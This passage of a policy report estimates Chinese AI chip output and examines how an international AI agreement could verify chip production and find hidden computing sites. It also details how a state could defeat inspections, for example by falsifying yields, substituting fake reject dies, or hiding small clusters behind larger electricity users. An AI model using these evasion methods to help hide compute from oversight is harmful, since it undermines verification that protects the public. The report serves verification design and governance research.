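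Even the reduced figure may be too high, because the 240,000 chips need 960,000 working stacks of HBM and Downing reports that no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume in late November. But Downing also reports that Huawei is shipping HBM under its own name without saying who makes it. If none of that HBM were made in China and Huawei had no other source of HBM for those chips, its total output for 2026 would fall to about 760,000 H100e.

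### Why other estimates differ

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that without smuggling, Huawei would make only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI's figure is at least five times higher, mainly because it counts sources of memory besides Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues left out chips with slower memory and the stockpile of foreign memory, which they expected to be gone by then. The two forecasts are close for chips that use only Chinese HBM.

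Patel and colleagues also calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited HBM and used all of China's advanced manufacturing capacity. The gap between 300,000 and 5 million shows how much the HBM shortage was holding back production, so a new source of HBM could raise output quickly.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, matching Epoch AI's estimate. The match is limited confirmation, because half of Epoch AI's total also comes from Huawei's plans, in this case a reported plan to ship 750,000 950PRs, and Huawei may miss its targets. Much lower figures have also circulated, including 200,000 Ascends. Patel and colleagues reject that figure because SMIC could make over a million dies with a small share of its capacity. They estimate that Huawei shipped 805,000 Ascends in 2025.

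The computing power of a given number of chips also depends on which models they are. Measured in H100e, the older 910C is faster than the 950 because it has larger dies. An inspector who knew only that Huawei had made 1.5 million Ascends could therefore only estimate their total computing power at somewhere between about 750,000 and 1.2 million H100e.

### Cambricon and the other Chinese designers

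Besides Huawei, the Chinese companies that design AI chips include Cambricon, Hygon, MetaX, Moore Threads, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. Cambricon aims to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2025, and up to 300,000 of them would be its most advanced models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounts for more than half of Cambricon's orders.

Most of these companies need the same scarce parts as Huawei. On Epoch AI's assumptions, the quarter of CXMT's HBM that doesn't go to Huawei would be enough for only about 70,000 chips with as much memory as a 950DT. Cambricon would have to find most of its memory elsewhere, use a slower type, or miss its target. Reuters reports that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have raised prices by 20 to 50% as memory costs made it harder to expand production.

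Estimates of Huawei's share of Chinese production vary. Chan cites the research firm IDC, which found that Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025 and that Huawei made about half of those sales. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips account for 80% of the computing power in Chinese-made chips. If Huawei's share in 2026 is between 50% and 80%, China's total production would be between 1.1 million and 1.8 million H100e. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because it assumes that other companies' chips are as powerful as Huawei's on average, and it would still be only 8% of Nvidia's output.

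The number of chip designers may matter more for an agreement than the additional computing power. An inspector who monitored only Huawei would miss hundreds of thousands of chips a year.

### What changes by 2030

Epoch AI projects that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would grow to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028. That would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's output, which would approach 100 million. Measured by memory speed, which often matters more for running models, the figure would be 3.2%.

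The reason for the gap changes over this period. Epoch AI splits it into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

CXMT's expansion should ease Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. By 2028, Huawei's weaker processors will be nearly as large a handicap as its shortage of memory. More HBM would still help. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it could make the equivalent of about 11 million Nvidia H100s.

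Huawei has brought forward part of its chip schedule, according to *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'* (Thompson, 2026). It now plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). An earlier launch would give Huawei more computing power per chip in 2027, but it would not increase memory production.

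In the longer term, Huawei hopes to get around SMIC's limits by stacking processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers can hold nearly twice as many transistors in the same area, and signals travel a shorter distance. Huawei has started with part of a phone processor and reports a 54% gain in density. It doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser dies in 2028.

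Yield is again the main obstacle. If 70% of small phone dies work, about half of the two-die stacks made from them will have two good dies. With dies of 800 square millimeters, fewer than 2% of stacks would. Huawei could avoid much of this waste by testing the dies first and stacking only the good ones, but it would still have to bond them accurately and remove hundreds of watts of heat. China can buy most of the bonding equipment abroad because current export controls don't cover it.

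In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China processes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year. That would be at most 18% of what Nvidia might produce in 2028, but about as much as the world bought in 2025. Epoch AI calls the calculation very rough, partly because Huawei hasn't released specifications for the chip it would be making.

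### Enough to compete, or enough to cheat

A compute threshold is a fixed amount, so comparisons with Nvidia are much less useful for judging whether China could break an agreement than for judging whether it can keep up in commercial AI or a race to build the most capable models. The table shows how long different parts of Huawei's 2026 output would take to reach two possible limits, assuming each H100e performs 10^15 useful operations a second.

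| Chips used | Computing power (H100e) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Ascends | 880,000 | 19 minutes | 32 hours |
| Ascends with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 2.3 hours | 10 days |
| 1% of all Ascends | 8,800 | 32 hours | 132 days |
| 1% of Ascends with Chinese HBM | 1,200 | 10 days | 2.6 years |

Under the lower limit, the shortage of HBM offers almost no protection. China could divert 1% of the chips it makes with its own HBM and finish a forbidden training run in 10 days, or about three weeks if the Ascends were half as efficient. Under the higher limit, it would have to divert a larger share or keep the site hidden for months. The estimates are also uncertain enough to hide a diversion. The unclear source of Huawei's HBM puts 120,000 H100e in doubt, almost 14 times 1% of Huawei's output.

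If China withdrew openly, new production would help it more slowly. Newly started wafers would take about five months to become finished chips, although wafers already in the factories would be ready sooner. At the 2026 rate, Huawei would then add about 73,000 H100e a month. It couldn't raise that rate much at first, because SMIC waits a long time for some equipment.

Chinese negotiators would also have reason to worry about new production, because Nvidia's output in 2026 averages about 1.9 million H100e a month, 26 times Huawei's. But Nvidia depends on TSMC's factories, which are mostly in Taiwan, and on memory that comes mainly from South Korea. The United States would therefore need other governments' cooperation to keep up that production after leaving an agreement, while China could continue on a smaller scale with factories on its own territory.

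## Bringing chip factories under an agreement

Inspectors can count new chips most reliably at the factory, before anyone can divert them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring from the production of processor dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), through testing, packaging and server assembly, until the chips are installed at a declared site. The United States and China could also cap yearly production so that neither built spare capacity for a quick breakout.

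A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests confirming a shutdown with satellite images and electricity data. That would work if the whole factory closed. But SMIC also makes phone processors, and if a factory kept running to make those, neither kind of data would show that it had stopped making AI chips.

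### What a state would declare

Aarne and Petrie propose registering chip factories (fabs) and some of the machines inside them. Inspectors would visit at random to check that each machine was on its registered production line and that no line was making unregistered AI chips.

According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a state could make chips secretly by underreporting a declared fab's output, hiding extra machines there, or building a fab that nobody else knows about. Inspectors could look for hidden machines by comparing the building with its floor plan, starting during construction, and by checking toolmakers' sales records.

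The list of fabs would need frequent updates. The US House Select Committee on the CCP cites a Reuters report that the Chinese chipmaker Huali was preparing a 7-nanometer (nm) line at its Shanghai fab with equipment from unidentified suppliers. As of April 2026, the United States had not put that fab on its trade blacklist.

Inspectors would also need a way to recognize AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest looking for large amounts of HBM and for circuits specialized in matrix multiplication. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has no HBM, so inspectors would have to examine the processor dies as well.

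### Balancing wafers against chips

To detect underreporting, inspectors can calculate how many chips a fab's silicon wafers should have produced. This example uses round numbers similar to the estimates for Huawei's two-die Ascend 950:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on the wafers | 1,000 wafers × 140 | 140,000 |
| Working dies | 35% of 140,000 | 49,000 |
| Packages started | 49,000 ÷ 2 | 24,500 |
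| Finished chips | 80% of 24,500 | 19,600 |

If the fab reports 19,600 chips, its records balance and every wafer is accounted for, even if 40% of the dies actually work. At that yield, the fab would have 7,000 extra dies, enough for 2,800 more finished chips. At about 0.5 H100e each, these chips could reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over eight days.

The yield is therefore the easiest figure to falsify, especially on a new process, where yields normally rise over time. Inspectors could check it by keeping all the rejected dies. A fab that diverted 7,000 working dies and reported them as rejects would have to show 91,000 rejects but would have only 84,000. If it made up the difference with fakes, inspectors who examined 38 rejects at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one. They would still have to recognize it, and a convincing fake might need real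 circuits on it, which would use up more wafers.

Searches at the gate could easily miss the theft, because 7,000 dies would fit in a three-liter box.

The memory maker's records provide another check. If each package needs four stacks of HBM, as Huawei's 950DT does, the declared packages would use 98,000 stacks and the secret ones another 14,000. To hide the difference, the state would have to falsify the memory maker's records to match the fab's. This check is much weaker for the 950PR, because its memory is probably a common type that CXMT also makes for other products.

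| What the factory reports | How inspectors could check it | How a state might defeat the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers bought | Suppliers' sales records | Use a supplier that falsifies its records |
| Wafers processed | Counters on the machines or their power supply | Tamper with the counters |
| Working dies | Counting and retesting rejects | Substitute fakes |
| Memory used | The memory maker's output | Use a common type of memory |
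| Finished chips | Searches at the gate and data center registers | Package stolen dies elsewhere |

The paper records are most useful when the companies answer to different governments, as TSMC in Taiwan and SK Hynix in South Korea do. SMIC and CXMT both answer to the Chinese government, so inspectors in China would have to rely more on machine counters and rejected dies.

### Checking that new chips carry the mechanism

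Even if the chips are counted correctly, the factory might leave out the agreed hardware-enabled mechanism or add a secret way to disable it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors review the design and then test randomly selected chips against it.

Aarne and Petrie describe how this could work for the guarantee processor in their flexHEG design. The factory could lock its equipment to the approved design, so that changing the design would require the international body's authorization. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and the processors would be assigned to test sites at random so that a state couldn't steer bad ones to a site it controlled. Each customer would also receive a random selection of devices, so a state couldn't arrange to buy a compromised batch.

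Inspectors would test about one finished device in 1,000 much more thoroughly, including photographing some of the circuits in detail. Aarne and Petrie calculate that this would give inspectors a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. If those devices were as fast as H100s, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, so a strict agreement might need more tests. A 95% chance would require testing three in 1,000, or 4,500 devices in a year's output of 1.5 million. Many of the tested devices would be unusable afterward, because inspectors would have to trigger the circuit that disables the chip.

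Staff could also expose a secret change to a chip's design. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that such changes normally require several layers of approval and leave a paper trail, which means many people at the company would know. A government could order them to keep quiet, but any of them could become a whistleblower.

After testing, a chain of custody would record who was responsible for each chip on its way to a monitored data center. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making the last recorded holder responsible if a chip disappears, which would give every company along the route a reason to guard against diversion. Once the chip arrived, it would go on the data center's register.

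### What the supply chokepoints can do

The world's reliance on a few companies could make this job easier. The main chokepoints are ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, TSMC's factories, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Koopmanschap and Barten add TSMC's advanced packaging, which no other company matches in scale or yield. Inspectors at these companies could count most new chips, and their governments could stop production if monitoring failed.

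This would mainly reassure China, because American chip designers depend on these suppliers. Inspectors in Taiwan and South Korea could count most American AI chips without entering a factory in the United States. Taiwan's political status complicates this, since China claims the island and would object to treating it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

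The same companies have much less control over Chinese production. SMIC already owns the deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines it uses. Foreign suppliers could deny it more machines, spare parts, repairs or design software, which would slow its expansion and gradually make its existing machines harder to maintain. But the House committee cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese fabs have upgraded older ASML machines with secondhand parts and outside engineers. Chinese toolmakers are also developing replacements.

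American inspectors would therefore need to enter Chinese fabs, where access is currently poor. According to a letter from members of Congress that the committee quotes, US officials need China's permission to check on exported equipment. A visit can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security staff escort the visitors. Random inspections would be a large change from this practice.

### Whether a state could hide a fab

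Koopmanschap and Barten think that a fab for frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build secretly, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also considers a covert supply chain very difficult to build. A state would need specialized machines, a steady supply of materials and many experienced engineers, and foreign intelligence agencies could look for all of these.

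Two changes would make hiding a fab easier. If China made all its own chipmaking tools, foreign sales records would no longer reveal a new fab. A lower compute threshold would also let a smaller or less advanced fab produce enough chips to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that even then, a secret fab would be easier to find than a secret data center large enough to break the agreement. But a fab that ran undetected for a year could supply many such data centers.

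Older manufacturing processes are a more immediate concern. Nvidia's V100, which TSMC began making on a 12 nm process in 2017, has a peak speed of about 125 trillion operations a second. If a state made 16,000 similar chips and ran them at half that speed, it could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, but 10^26 FLOP would take more than three years.

Those chips would not take long to make. A wafer has room for roughly 60 dies as large as the V100's, so if half of them worked, 16,000 chips would need about 530 wafers. A fab that processed 5,000 wafers a month could start those wafers in a little over three days. The state would also need memory for the chips and about 5 megawatts of power to run them, roughly four times what H100s with the same output would use.

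With processes this old, a state could make AI dies without hiding a fab, by using a declared line that normally produced chips for cars or appliances. Scher and colleagues' draft defines advanced chips as those made at 28 nm or below, which would cover such a line. But inspectors would then have to watch many more fabs, most of which never make AI chips. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, they could watch the older fabs much less closely.

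### The choice over export controls

Supporters of American export controls argue that the controls keep China's output of uncovered chips small. The House committee's best evidence is the ban on EUV lithography machines, which the Netherlands has kept out of China since 2019. The committee says China still can't make 5 nm chips at scale. Export controls may also simplify an agreement by keeping AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part.

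Critics reply that the controls encourage China to build fabs that no foreign mechanism covers. Chan (2026) told the committee that the controls had slowed China's AI development in the near term but might speed up its chip development in the medium and long term. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies supplied 41%. China already planned in 2014 to become a leader in chips by 2030, but Chan argues that American restrictions made self-sufficiency a much higher priority.

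The market figures are weak evidence that China is making more chips than it otherwise would, because a ban on Nvidia's best chips would raise Chinese companies' market share even if their output stayed the same. Equipment purchases are more informative. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. The committee concludes that the controls were too narrow, and it wants countrywide controls and a ban on servicing tools in advanced fabs. But Chinese companies could also have been stocking up because they expected tighter controls.

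An alternative is to sell China covered chips, in the hope that it will stay dependent on them and build fewer of its own. Nobody has tried this, but sales of uncovered chips give some idea of what might happen. In January 2026, the United States began case-by-case reviews of license applications to export Nvidia's H200 to China. China approved purchases by three of its largest technology companies, and the committee cites reports that they could receive more than 400,000 chips. That is almost half of Huawei's expected output for 2026, measured in H100e.

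China seems to have treated these imports as a supplement to its own chips rather than a replacement. The committee says China is directing less demanding work to Chinese chips and using H200s to keep its best models competitive. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better." But Chinese developers still find Nvidia's chips easier to use, so a reliable supply of them might weaken demand for Huawei's.

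For an agreement, the number of uncovered chips China makes matters more than the number of covered chips it buys. If China bought 400,000 covered chips and Huawei's output stayed the same, it would have more computing power and just as many uncovered chips. Halving Huawei's output would matter under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because a secret training run would need a larger share of the remaining output. It would make little difference under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because even 1% of Huawei's current output would be enough for a secret run. A strict agreement would need inspectors in the fabs under either policy.

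The two policies are also compatible, because a government can sell chips while restricting the tools to make them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members could normally buy chips from one another, but the United States and China would both have to approve every transfer of chipmaking equipment. The draft treats equipment more strictly because chips last only a few years, while a fab can keep producing them long after a state leaves the agreement. China might not accept an American veto over its tool purchases. The United States could offer to approve tools for fabs that admit inspectors. This would give China a reason to open its fabs, but it would also increase the number of chips China could make after withdrawing.

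### If a chipmaking state stays outside

The effect of a state's absence depends on what it makes. If South Korea stayed out, Samsung and SK Hynix could sell HBM to any state that wanted to make uncovered chips. But both companies need foreign equipment, so members could pressure them by withholding it. The Netherlands would be harder to replace or pressure quickly, because ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines.

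Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, members would normally deny non-members AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Sales of other advanced chips and the tools to make them would need permission. Members could also stop non-members from renting AI chips over the internet. A state that joined could make and own AI chips under monitoring without facing these restrictions, which would give most countries a strong reason to sign.

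These measures would be least effective against China, which has its own fabs and a large stock of foreign tools. The United States would be unlikely to accept strict limits while China freely made chips outside the agreement, so the draft treats both countries as essential.

Membership also doesn't guarantee that a state will keep installing the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie point out that no technical barrier would stop a country with independent chip production from making chips without it. They expect members to keep renegotiating which chips need the mechanism as technology changes. If those talks failed, a state with its own fabs could start making chips without the mechanism, while a state that relied on imports would have to find a supplier willing to sell them.

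## Finding undeclared computing sites

Monitoring factories would keep new chips from going missing, but it wouldn't find chips that a state had already hidden. To use them, the state would need a building, electricity, cooling, equipment and staff. All of these can leave evidence, and larger sites usually leave more of it. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW), while one with 100 draws about 0.1 MW.

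| Method | What it can reveal | When it fails | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment, substations | The site looks like an ordinary building | Nobody's |
| Aircraft and drones | The same features in finer detail | The site has no unusual features | The searched state's, to enter its airspace |
| Electricity records | Large loads that run day and night | The site shares a larger user's meter, or the records are false | Electricity companies' |
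| Inspections | The chips themselves | Inspectors don't know which building to visit | The searched state's |
| Supplier records | Purchases of chips and other equipment | The recorded buyer isn't the real one | Suppliers' |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Few people know, and they are loyal | The searched state's, for the best results |
| National intelligence | Informants' reports, communications, computer files | Outsiders can't tell | Nobody's |

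### What satellites can see

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a large data center seen from above usually has a substation, rows of backup generators, cooling equipment with visible fans, and a big hall with a flat, pale roof. A warehouse can have the same kind of roof, but it has trucks and loading bays around it instead.

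Satellite images are especially useful for tracking construction. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. A state building a large new site in secret would also have to do months of work in view of satellites.

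Finished sites are harder to find. The analyst who studied Ajman knew where to look, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that searching from scratch may not work even for data centers of 50 to 100 MW or more, because their designs vary and some look like other industrial buildings.

The best evidence on how small a data center satellites can detect comes from a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer, which Koopmanschap and Barten describe. Clymer tested a program that classifies satellite images by whether they show a data center. It found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the detection limit could be anywhere in that range, which corresponds to roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100 equivalents.

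Large computing sites are easier to spot than small ones because of their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100e fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container, and its air conditioners look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

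Aircraft can take more detailed pictures. In spring 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. But a state can close its airspace to foreign aircraft. Heat-sensing satellites might help, since a building full of chips gives off a lot of heat. One launched in March 2026 can show details 3.5 meters across, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests testing such images on data centers.

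These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think the largest would be hard to conceal. A site with 10,000 H100e could reach 10^26 FLOP in about four months, so satellites alone can't enforce even a fairly high limit on training. This judgment is uncertain because the 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

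### What electricity records can show

An electricity company will know about any customer that uses 10 MW, but not necessarily what the customer does with the power. Large, constant demand can also come from smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137 with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a site that draws only 0.1 MW to be indistinguishable by its power use from millions of medium-sized businesses.

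Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic. The study covers the United States and starts with clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave undeclared. Including cooling, such a cluster uses about 26 kilowatts (kW), as much as 20 American homes. It would be obvious on a household's meter, but about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW.

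What gives the cluster away is that it never stops. Parshall measures this with the load factor:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

A building's load factor is its average power use divided by its peak use. It is about 0.5 for a typical business, because businesses use less electricity at night, and close to 1 for a cluster that trains AI models around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share applied to all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,000 to visit. In a computer model of the country's commercial buildings, the share is far lower, which would leave about 14.

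Electricity companies already find smaller loads than this. According to court filings, Sacramento's utility gave police lists of homes whose power use averaged more than 3.8 kW, to help find cannabis growers. The practice led to a lawsuit, so an agreement might need new laws before inspectors could use such records.

Utilities can detect stolen electricity by comparing the amount entering each part of their network with the total on customers' meters, but this method would miss a hidden AI site that paid its bills. BC Hydro used it in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility installed smart meters and later compared the totals, treating a gap larger than normal losses as a sign of theft. BC Hydro says the whole program cut theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that there had been 3,000 to 4,800 illegal sites,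 each using 20 to 32 kW for lighting alone.

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is a less encouraging example. The government told officials to look for abnormal electricity use, and data from mining pools, in which miners combine their computing power, showed almost no activity in China that August. In September, China's share of the world total was 22%, which researchers at Cambridge University took as a sign of significant covert mining. The crackdown was only months old, so later searches may have found more. Still, the government had missed many sites even though it wanted to find them and had access to the grid's records.

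### How many random inspections it would take

Simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) suggest that training spread over many small sites could pass every threshold proposed so far, though at a rising cost. Inspectors therefore can't look only for large buildings.

Small sites are hardest to find when they share a meter with a much larger electricity user. Parshall assumes that electricity records reveal a site unless its host uses at least five times as much electricity as the site. About 235,000 places in the United States use enough electricity to hide a 16-chip site under this assumption.

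Inspectors would visit these places at random, as they would when sampling declared chips. They would need to find only one site to learn that a hidden network existed. The number of visits is

inspections = *N* × [1 − (1 − *g*)^(1/*S*)] ÷ *d*

where *N* is the number of possible hosts, *S* is the number of hidden sites, *g* is the desired chance of finding at least one, and *d* is the chance that a visit to the right place succeeds.

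Suppose there are 130 hidden sites, inspectors want a 95% chance of finding one, and they never overlook chips that are there. Then

0.05^(1/130) ≈ 0.9772

235,000 × (1 − 0.9772) ≈ 5,350 inspections

Parshall allows two years for the search because, under a treaty that slowed AI progress, a training run that started later with better chips and methods would overtake one that took longer than two years. Inspectors would therefore need to make about 2,700 visits a year, compared with about 30,000 a year by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency.

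That calculation assumes inspectors know how large the hidden sites are. If they don't, they have to search the possible hosts for every size. The table gives Parshall's rounded estimates for that case.

| Size of the hidden training run | Inspections a year for a 90% chance | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33,000 | 40,000 | 53,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5,400 | 6,700 | 9,800 |
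| 10^27 FLOP | 620 | 800 | 1,200 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites or bigger ones. Fewer than 1,000 places in the country could disguise a site with about 2,000 chips, so inspectors could visit nearly all of them within two years. The right target, whether 90% or 99%, depends on what it would take to deter a cheater.

Inspectors would miss some sites even when they visited the right place. If such visits succeeded only half the time, the 2,700 visits a year would rise to about 5,400. Electricity records would also miss some sites. Parshall tested a very simple check that flags any meter whose monthly use rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. When Parshall added a hidden site's load to records from 804 real meters, the check missed 17 to 26% of the sites that the calculation assumes electricity records would expose. Allowing for these misses roughly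 doubles the number of inspections again, to about 10,000 a year, which is still only a third of OSHA's total.

A better check might look for the rhythmic changes in power use during training, which meters can detect inside declared data centers. Parshall added the power use of real training jobs to recordings from Caltech's electricity network and could often detect the jobs from outside the building. False alarms are the main obstacle to doing this nationally. The United States has about 200,000 feeders, the lines that carry electricity from substations toward customers. If each produced one false alarm a day, inspectors would get 6 million a month.

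Random inspections are much less useful under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a single 16-chip cluster could reach in two years. To have a 95% chance of finding one such cluster among 235,000 possible hosts within those two years, inspectors would have to visit 95% of them. That is about 112,000 inspections a year, nearly four times as many as OSHA makes.

### When the government is the one cheating

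Parshall's results apply to a government searching its own country for a private developer. They assume accurate meters and unrestricted access for inspectors. In an agreement between the United States and China, the suspected cheater may be the government itself, which could falsify the electricity records or bar inspectors from certain buildings. The study also leaves out sites that generate their own electricity.

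The main reason not to rely on electricity records in a treaty is that the government being inspected could influence the companies that keep them. State-owned companies run China's grid, so American inspectors would be asking one part of the Chinese state for evidence against another. The United States has many electricity companies, some of them private, but Chinese officials would still worry that the US government could order them to alter their records. Each government could use electricity records to make its own companies comply, but this would do little to reassure the other side.

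Inspectors could install their own sealed meters on a random sample of feeders. These would show whether the electricity companies' totals were accurate, but not what was happening behind a large customer's meter. They could also expose how much power military bases use, which neither country would like.

Foreign inspectors are also unlikely to get thousands of visits a year. Rahman gives a figure of 18 a year for the short-notice inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities from 2011. At that rate, inspectors would make 36 visits in two years. Their chance of finding one of 130 sites among 235,000 possible hosts would be

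1 − (1 − 36 ÷ 235,000)^130 ≈ 2%

With so few visits, inspectors would need good information about where to go. If intelligence narrowed the search to 100 buildings, one of which contained the chips, inspectors would have a 36% chance of finding them with the same 36 visits.

A state might refuse to let inspectors visit an undeclared computing site. Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could presume a violation if a state won't cooperate, as they do in nuclear safeguards. This would discourage states from turning inspectors away, but both countries would also want to keep inspectors out of the many secret buildings that contain no AI chips.

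### What suppliers know

Baker and colleagues point out that data centers contain many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could help reveal a hidden site. For example, a company that sold large chillers for a small building might be able to tell inspectors where it delivered them.

Records usually show who bought chips better than they show where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI knows who owns most of the world's AI chips, but its catalog of data centers gives locations for only 15% of those chips. That share would be higher if Epoch AI had also looked for smaller sites, but these leave fewer permits, news reports and company documents to find.

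Financial investigators could look for unexplained spending. Rahman expects them to notice private companies in market economies that spend millions or billions of dollars on secret computing. A government has more ways to disguise its spending, and shell companies can hide the real buyer, as Sophgo allegedly did for Huawei.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

States could start using human sources sooner than most technical methods because human sources don't require new equipment. Baker and colleagues include human sources in their six verification layers but treat satellite images, supplier information and searches for hidden sites only as supplements, because a state could evade these methods even if inspectors used them well.

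Employees can report a false declaration only if they know what their employer declared. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees see some of the declaration in confidence. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. They could report anonymously and receive a reward.

The US financial regulator, the SEC, already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting chip smuggling, according to Rahman. But a Chinese engineer who reported a secret government site would need protection more than money, and the United States could offer little protection while the engineer and their family were still in China.

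Inspectors use interviews to find people who reveal a violation by accident. To hide one, several accomplices would have to tell the same false story, even when asked unexpected questions about it. To protect trade secrets, both sides could agree in advance on the topics inspectors may ask about.

Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept communications and break into computers without the other state's permission. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But an intelligence agency may refuse to share its evidence for fear of exposing its source. A tip that leads inspectors to the right building avoids this problem, because everyone can then see the chips.

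### How the number of people changes the odds

Human sources become more useful as more people know about a violation. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *q* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, the same formula as for sampling declared chips.

Baker and colleagues counted the people named as contributors to several well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4, including 85 core contributors, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. The table uses these numbers, plus a small team of 30, with two invented values for *q*.

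| People who know | Chance of a report if *q* is 1% | Chance of a report if *q* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 85 | 57% | 8% |
| 287 | 94% | 25% |
| 1,254 | More than 99.9% | 71% |

Each person's willingness to talk matters as much as the size of the group. A government can choose loyal staff, watch them and threaten severe punishment, which makes all of them less likely to report. Rahman therefore rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private developers but not against states.

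The lists of contributors are also only a rough guide to how many people would know about an undeclared site. An engineer could help design a model without learning that it would be trained at one. But the lists omit the people who build data centers, repair the machines and deliver equipment, and some of them would see the site.

Splitting a project among many small sites makes it harder to see from above but involves more people who might notice and report it. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip site needs about one hands-on repair a year, so one or two full-time technicians could look after 130 sites. But the project would also involve up to 130 hosts, along with electricians, internet installers and building staff. If three people at each site noticed something unusual, 390 people would have something to report.

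Automation could make human sources less useful for finding secret sites. Baker and colleagues expect that as AI takes over more programming and research, a secret project may need fewer engineers. It would still need people to build and maintain the site, but they might not know what the chips were for.

The hardest case to detect is therefore a single site that is too small for satellites to recognize and has a small, loyal staff. With 3,000 H100s, it would need more than a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, and a leak, a tip or a suspicious purchase could expose it during that time. But it could reach 10^24 FLOP in four days, probably before anyone outside had begun to look for it.

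## How better algorithms shrink the hardware a violation needs

A hidden site that is too small to break an agreement today could become large enough within a few years without gaining a single chip. Algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of computing yields, rises as developers find better training methods and better data. Researchers measure an improvement by comparing what two methods need to produce equally capable models:

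efficiency gain = computing needed with the old method ÷ computing needed with the new one

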